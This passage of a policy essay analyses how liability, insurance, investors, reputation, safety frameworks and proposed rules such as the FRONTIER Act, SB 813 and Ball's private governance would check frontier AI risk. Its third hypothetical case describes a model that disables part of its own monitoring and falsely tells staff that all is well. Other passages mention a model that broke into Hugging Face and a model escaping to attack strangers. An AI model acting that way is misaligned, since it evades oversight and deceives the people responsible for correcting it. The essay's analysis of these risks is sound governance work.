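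SB 53 partly fills this gap in California. A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It also protects only reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so a post on X would not count.

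Private contracts can silence people too. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from those promises. This is a good example of reputation changing a company's behavior without a law. The practice became public, involved a single company, and offended the staff and recruits OpenAI needed.

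If a company drops a non-disparagement agreement, the people it covered can criticize the company, but they usually still have to keep its trade secrets. A former researcher can say that the company is reckless but may face a lawsuit for publishing the test results that would prove it. As a result, people who may have seen specific evidence tend to give the public only general warnings.

### The wider public

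Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI, according to paddo. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning itself was familiar. Most people who saw it had little direct influence over Anthropic. They could stop using Claude, if they used it at all, or object to a new data centre near their homes.

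The public's main power is to elect people who will pass stricter laws. Much of its influence therefore depends on the threat of regulation, and would disappear if everyone were confident that no AI law would ever pass. Public anger is also likely to fall on the whole industry, including companies that had no part in causing it.

### When companies share a reputation

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that after Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, other German carmakers' annual sales fell by 34.6% and buyers valued their cars at $2,057 less on average. Nuclear power has suffered on a larger scale. The Fukushima accident in 2011 led Japan to shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and Trout notes that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also strengthened campaigns against nuclear power in other countries.

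When companies share a reputation, each benefits from the others' precautions and is tempted to spend too little on its own. Suppose a disaster at any one of five AI developers would cost each of them $20 billion in lost business. One developer could reduce its own annual chance of causing the disaster by one percentage point for $300 million a year. That would save it only $200 million a year on average, so it declines, although the precaution would also save its four rivals a combined $800 million a year.

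Even well-intentioned developers can release a dangerous model by mistake, and the risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose ten developers all want only to benefit humanity, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With three developers, it would be about 14%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because one developer acting on its own mistaken judgment can expose everyone to the danger.

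But the four rivals with $800 million at stake also have a good reason to make the fifth behave. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realized that they were "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, gives operators report cards and recommends improvements. An operator has to belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

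It is an imperfect model for the baseline, because the regulator could revoke an operator's licence and the constant threat of stricter rules helped sustain the system. Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to hide their problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle before more came out.

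AI developers may not share a reputation as closely as nuclear operators do. In the Pentagon dispute, customers could easily tell OpenAI from Anthropic, and one company gained from the other's trouble. If the public made the same distinction after a disaster, a careful developer would have less to fear from a careless rival and less reason to police it. After an accident with a runaway agent, though, most people would probably ask whether any company could control such systems.

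The AI industry's closest equivalent to the nuclear institute is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum has published guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information should help correct honest mistakes, because a developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe may learn otherwise from a rival.

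Trout thinks the forum might be the beginning of mutual policing but has "a very long way to go". Competitors have to trust one another with sensitive information and avoid breaking competition law. The forum also lacks the nuclear institute's powers. It does not inspect its members' laboratories, and developers do not need its approval to buy insurance or release a model. If a member ignored the others' warnings, the others could expel it or criticize it in public, but in the baseline they would have no AI regulator to give their evidence to.

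## Three cases run through every mechanism, and the comparison with measurable rules

A gap in one mechanism matters less if another covers it. Three hypothetical cases show how well the six mechanisms cover one another's gaps when no law targets frontier AI.

### A death, a crime and a deception

Suppose a man confides in a chatbot every night for months. The chatbot agrees with him that his life is hopeless, and he kills himself. If his family sues, they have the chat log, and a court can order the developer to hand over its internal warnings. Reputation matters too, because the victim was a customer and other customers may fear for their own families. OpenAI and Character.AI both added protections for young users after families sued them, so a lawsuit may protect later users, though it comes too late for the man. Insurers can help a little, since such claims are frequent enough to price.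 Safety frameworks contribute almost nothing, because they deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI.

In the second case, criminals use a model to find flaws in common business software and do $50 billion of damage to thousands of firms that never bought the model. The developer's safety framework is the mechanism most likely to work in time, because the leading developers test for hacking ability before release. But the developer judges the results itself. A company as rich as Anthropic could pay $50 billion, so the victims' main problem would be proving that the model made the difference and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the criminals. The insurance that OpenAI reportedly held in 2025 would cover 0.6% of the loss. The developer's customers have little reason to leave, because they lost nothing.

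In the third case, a developer uses a new model only internally, to write code. The model switches off part of the monitoring and tells staff that everything is working. Nobody has been hurt, so nobody can sue for damages, and an insurer has no claim to pay. The safety framework can expose the deception only if staff look for it and catch it. A prospectus might warn in general terms about models that conceal their aims, as Anthropic's did. An engineer who told a journalist would have little legal protection.

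Courts could make it easier to sue if such a model later attacked a stranger. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence, borrowed from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling a deliberate crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Judges could adopt this without a new statute, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed.

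The table lists the tests each mechanism would probably pass. The test of severe harm to outsiders does not apply to the chatbot death because the victim was a user.

| Mechanism | Chatbot death | $50 billion crime | Deception inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | None | Timing, partly | None |
| Safety frameworks | None | Timing; the other three partly | Timing; the other three partly |
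| Liability | Information; change of course | Information, but late; change of course and severe harm, partly | None |
| Insurance | Change of course, partly | None | None |
| Investors | Information, partly | Information, partly | Information and timing, partly |
| Reputation | Information; change of course | Change of course, partly | Information, partly, if someone leaks |

The mechanisms work best in the chatbot case. In the other two, early action depends almost entirely on the developer's own framework.

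### Whether weak layers add up to a strong one

Six unreliable checks can make a reliable system if their misses are independent. If each check misses a danger half the time, all six miss it about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

Now suppose all six checks rely on what the company discloses, and it discloses half of its dangers. Every check catches the disclosed dangers and misses the others. Each still has a miss rate of 50%, but they all miss the same dangers, so the joint miss rate is also 50%.

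Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 40% of dangers stay hidden inside the company, and each check misses one in six of the rest. Each check then misses 50% overall, as before:

0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

All six miss together in

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁶ ≈ 0.40

of cases. A seventh check of the same kind would make no visible difference. But if outsiders could uncover half of the hidden dangers, the joint miss rate would fall to about 20%. A rule that gives outsiders their own view of the company can therefore be worth more than several new mechanisms that depend on its disclosures.

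Even an honest company cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed, as OpenAI found with the model that broke into Hugging Face.

Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks depend most on disclosure, since the company usually supplies the only evidence that it has kept them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to check whether the measures companies claim to take reduce the main risks. Insurers and investors also rely mostly on what the company tells them. Reputation does not depend on the company's disclosures when a victim or an employee speaks out. Liability depends on them least, because a court can force a company to produce documents, but only once someone has sued, and it cannot obtain the results of a test that the company never ran.

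Insurers and investors also respond to what courts award, so if the victims of the $50 billion crime cannot prove their case, liability, insurance and investor pressure all weaken. These connections can also help, since a single leaked test result could lead to a lawsuit, alarm insurers and drive away customers in the same week.

The arithmetic also favors the baseline, because it assumes that anyone who notices a danger can stop it. An investor who notices one may only be able to sell their shares.

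### The argument for an imperfect rule

The case for a measurable rule over the no-regulation baseline has three premises:

1. The baseline gives little assurance about severe harm to third parties.
2. The rule adds some information or restraint.
3. The rule does not weaken the baseline by more than it adds.

If all three are true, the rule improves assurance even if it measures danger badly. The improvement may or may not be worth what the rule costs developers and the government.

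The first premise is well supported for the $50 billion crime and the internal deception. A defender of the baseline could reply that a rich developer has good reason to fear a $50 billion judgment, and that OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in 2026 without being ordered to. That is evidence of useful deterrence, but outsiders still could not tell a careful developer from a lucky one. The premise is much weaker for chatbot deaths, where courts already bring out evidence and companies have changed their products.

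The second premise depends on what the rule measures. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes it, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, and assess its impact. It leaves the technical details to the company, so it would add little for a developer that already has a detailed safety framework.

A Chinese standard for generative AI is much easier to check. Developers must keep one bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. But the standard measures refusals, so a model could meet both limits while deceiving its developer.

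The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed, comes closer to covering the internal deception case. Under the bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A duty to report such incidents would bring out information that might never emerge under the baseline. The developer would still have to notice the deception first, which is a good reason to also give outside verifiers continuing access.

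The argument depends most on the third premise. A rule can weaken the baseline if passing a test helps a developer in court, reassures the public too much, or draws effort away from risks that nobody measures.

### Passing a test as a defence in court

Under ordinary tort law, a company generally cannot escape liability just by showing it followed the rules. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small set of reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive". A jury can usually consider compliance as evidence of care. In strict product liability cases, some courts won't admit it, because liability there depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether its maker was careful.

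They expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones. An established industry practice is good evidence of reasonable care because it reflects long experience of accidents, and AI standards have very little such experience behind them.

Breaking a safety statute usually hurts a developer in court more than obeying it helps, and Lawfare notes that courts may even treat the breach as conclusive evidence of negligence. An ordinary safety rule may therefore strengthen liability overall.

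The main exceptions come from lawmakers. Some state statutes presume that a product was not defective if it met certain standards. The victim can overcome that presumption, as happened in a 2021 Texas case against Toyota. Other statutes make compliance effectively conclusive for a narrow class of products. Federal rules can also block a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices.

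The May 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have given AI developers certified by an approved private body a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The governor signed a very different version, without the presumption, in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts would probably have treated audits in much the same way without the law.

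SB 3444, an Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, would have gone much further by shielding frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". BillTrack50 notes that a developer could meet the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass and set a very low bar. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* finds that state bills on AI liability typically follow Texas in protecting companies from product liability suits if they adopt outside standards.

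### How a useful test can increase the danger

Suppose a rich developer has a 1% chance each year of enabling the $50 billion crime, and an $80 million safeguard would halve that chance. If the victims have a 40% chance of winning in court, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected damages by 0.5% × $50 billion × 40%, or $100 million a year, so the developer buys it.

Now suppose the government requires a test that removes a tenth of the original risk, leaving 0.9%. The result depends on how courts treat a developer that passes the test.

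| | Victims' chance of winning | Average yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 40% | $100 million | Yes | 0.5% |
| **Rule with no effect in court** | 40% | $90 million | Yes | 0.45% |
| **Rule that helps the defence** | 30% | $67.5 million | No | 0.9% |

The test is useful in itself, but in the last row requiring it nearly doubles the chance of disaster compared with having no rule, because the developer then has a reason to drop a better safeguard. In this example, the rule helps only if the victims' chance of winning stays above about 36%.

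This can happen only if lawsuits were already influencing the developer. If the victims had just a 5% chance of winning, the safeguard would save the developer $12.5 million a year, too little for the developer to buy it even without the rule. The test would then reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9%, regardless of its effect in court. The first and third premises therefore support each other, because a rule can take away less when the baseline achieves less. A legal defence is a serious drawback in cases like the chatbot death, where lawsuits work fairly well, but a much smaller one where victims could hardly ever win.

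### Reassurance and diverted effort

A pass can reassure people more than it should. Customers may stop asking questions, and legislators may decide that the problem is solved. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies as a warning, because their ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. California's SB 813 requires the state to announce prominently that its criteria do not endorse any AI system, but customers may see only that the company passed.

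Customers rarely put much pressure on developers over third-party harm, though, so reassuring them removes little of it. It is more dangerous to reassure the people inside the company who decide whether to keep looking for problems.

A rule can also divert safety staff from other risks. If 30 of a developer's 100 safety staff move to a compulsory test, the remaining risks get 30% less attention unless the company hires replacements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that plans for independent verification focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They want verifiers to examine other risks too, as well as how people use a finished product. A verifier that tested only for bioweapons knowledge would probably miss the behaviour behind the chatbot death.

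But a narrow measure has advantages. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective with a defined set of expectations. Without one, a company and its auditor can argue indefinitely about what counts as a pass. Measures also differ in how much they divert safety researchers from other work. Counting training compute takes little of a researcher's time, whereas a long series of tests could occupy a whole team.

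A federal rule could also displace state rules, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly replace other AI laws, which are not part of the baseline. According to BillTrack50, it would preserve state authority over areas such as consumer protection.

The third premise is therefore fairly safe to assume for a rule that requires incident reports or outside access and doesn't restrict lawsuits. It is doubtful for a rule that offers immunity for passing a test, unless the test is very good.

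### Dean Ball's bargain

Private governance offers a way to get better tests. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, would work as follows:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
- A developer can choose to join one. The body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
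- While the developer remains certified, nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
- The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- If a private body neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection.

The last rule discourages developers from all choosing the most lenient body, because one client's disaster could expose the others to lawsuits.

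Ball's best argument against holding AI developers liable for their users' wrongdoing is that he thinks AI will become a foundation for other activity, like the telephone. If a criminal uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Negligence liability depends on what harm a company could foresee, and almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of general intelligence, so a developer could be held liable for almost anything people do wrong with its models.

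He also doubts that tort law puts the cost on the right company. In 2025 a Chinese startup marketed an AI agent called Manus, which used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame. Victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, while a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines pays out about 85% to victims.

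These are good reasons to prefer expert standards to verdicts by randomly chosen juries. But the comparison with telephones supports replacing liability with regulation, and Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison also fits some kinds of misuse better than others, because a model may supply the part of a plan that a criminal could not have worked out alone, while a phone line only carries messages.

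The bargain keeps a developer liable for harm from its own use of a model, so it would not protect the developer in the case where an internal model escaped and attacked strangers. In the chatbot case, the family and the developer would probably argue over whether the man had misused the product. The victims of the $50 billion crime would lose most, because under the full safe harbour they could not recover anything in tort from a certified developer that had been merely careless.

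Ball suggests that lawmakers could instead limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, for instance property damage below $500 million. Above that limit, a certified developer could have either no protection or a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. The $50 billion crime is a hundred times that limit, so its victims could sue. This seems much better than the full safe harbour, because a developer would get predictable rules for ordinary misuse and still have reason to fear a disaster.

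Ball describes voluntary certification as a market test against ordinary tort law, but only developers get to choose between them. A developer will join if certification costs it less than lawsuits would, even though victims might prefer ordinary tort law. Certification is also least attractive where tort law is weakest, because a developer that expects few successful lawsuits gains little from immunity.

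### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require developers to hire one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which presents an earlier version of the idea, distinguishes it from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, decides the outcomes.

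The proposal addresses two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current, while companies and industry standards bodies have the skill but do not answer to the public. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, giving them a reason to invest in better ways of testing models. In theory they could not compete by being lax, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

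Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. It appoints experts to judge whether the testing justifies "high confidence" that the best available attacks would not get a model to help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts reassess the licensed companies often at first, and replace the general principle with more precise measures as they learn. This addresses the problem of fixed proxies well, because the measure can improve without a new law each time.

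Licensing private regulators works less well for disasters than for ordinary accidents. A government can count self-driving car crashes and withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients' cars crash too often. It has no comparable count for AI-assisted pandemics, so it would have to judge the regulator by its tests, which are themselves proxies.

The market would also be small. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. A regulator that depends on one developer for much of its income has a strong reason to please that developer. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the scheme fails if the government does not supervise the regulators properly, and cite the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

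### Where private governance still needs a law

Neither proposal would work in the baseline, because both need a statute. Ball's needs one to create the commission and take away victims' right to sue. Hadfield and Clark's needs one to set the outcomes, issue the licences and compel developers to buy the service. Trout thinks schemes of this kind try to recreate what already exists, because insurance is a mature industry with experienced companies, but his own plan also needs a law, to make catastrophe insurance compulsory.

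The FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers is closer to regulatory markets than to Ball's bargain, because the largest developers could not opt out. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, unless it showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make it. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report weaknesses. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the bill because verifiers would judge whether a company's whole framework is adequate, so Congress would not have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date. But the bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that.

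California's SB 813 shows how much a voluntary scheme loses when developers get no legal protection for joining. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version, backed by Fathom, in which companies would have accepted a higher standard of care in return for some protection from liability. The final law requires the state to set criteria for verifiers by January 2028. Verifiers can charge the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Hiring a verifier brings no immunity, so victims keep their rights. But no developer has to hire one, so a developer with something to hide can avoid assessment.

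Without a statute, developers could still pay outside experts to examine their models, as OpenAI does in its pilot with four organizations. Those experts might well find the internal deception before it hurt anyone. But nobody could require developers to give them access, act on what they found, or renew their contracts after an unwelcome report.
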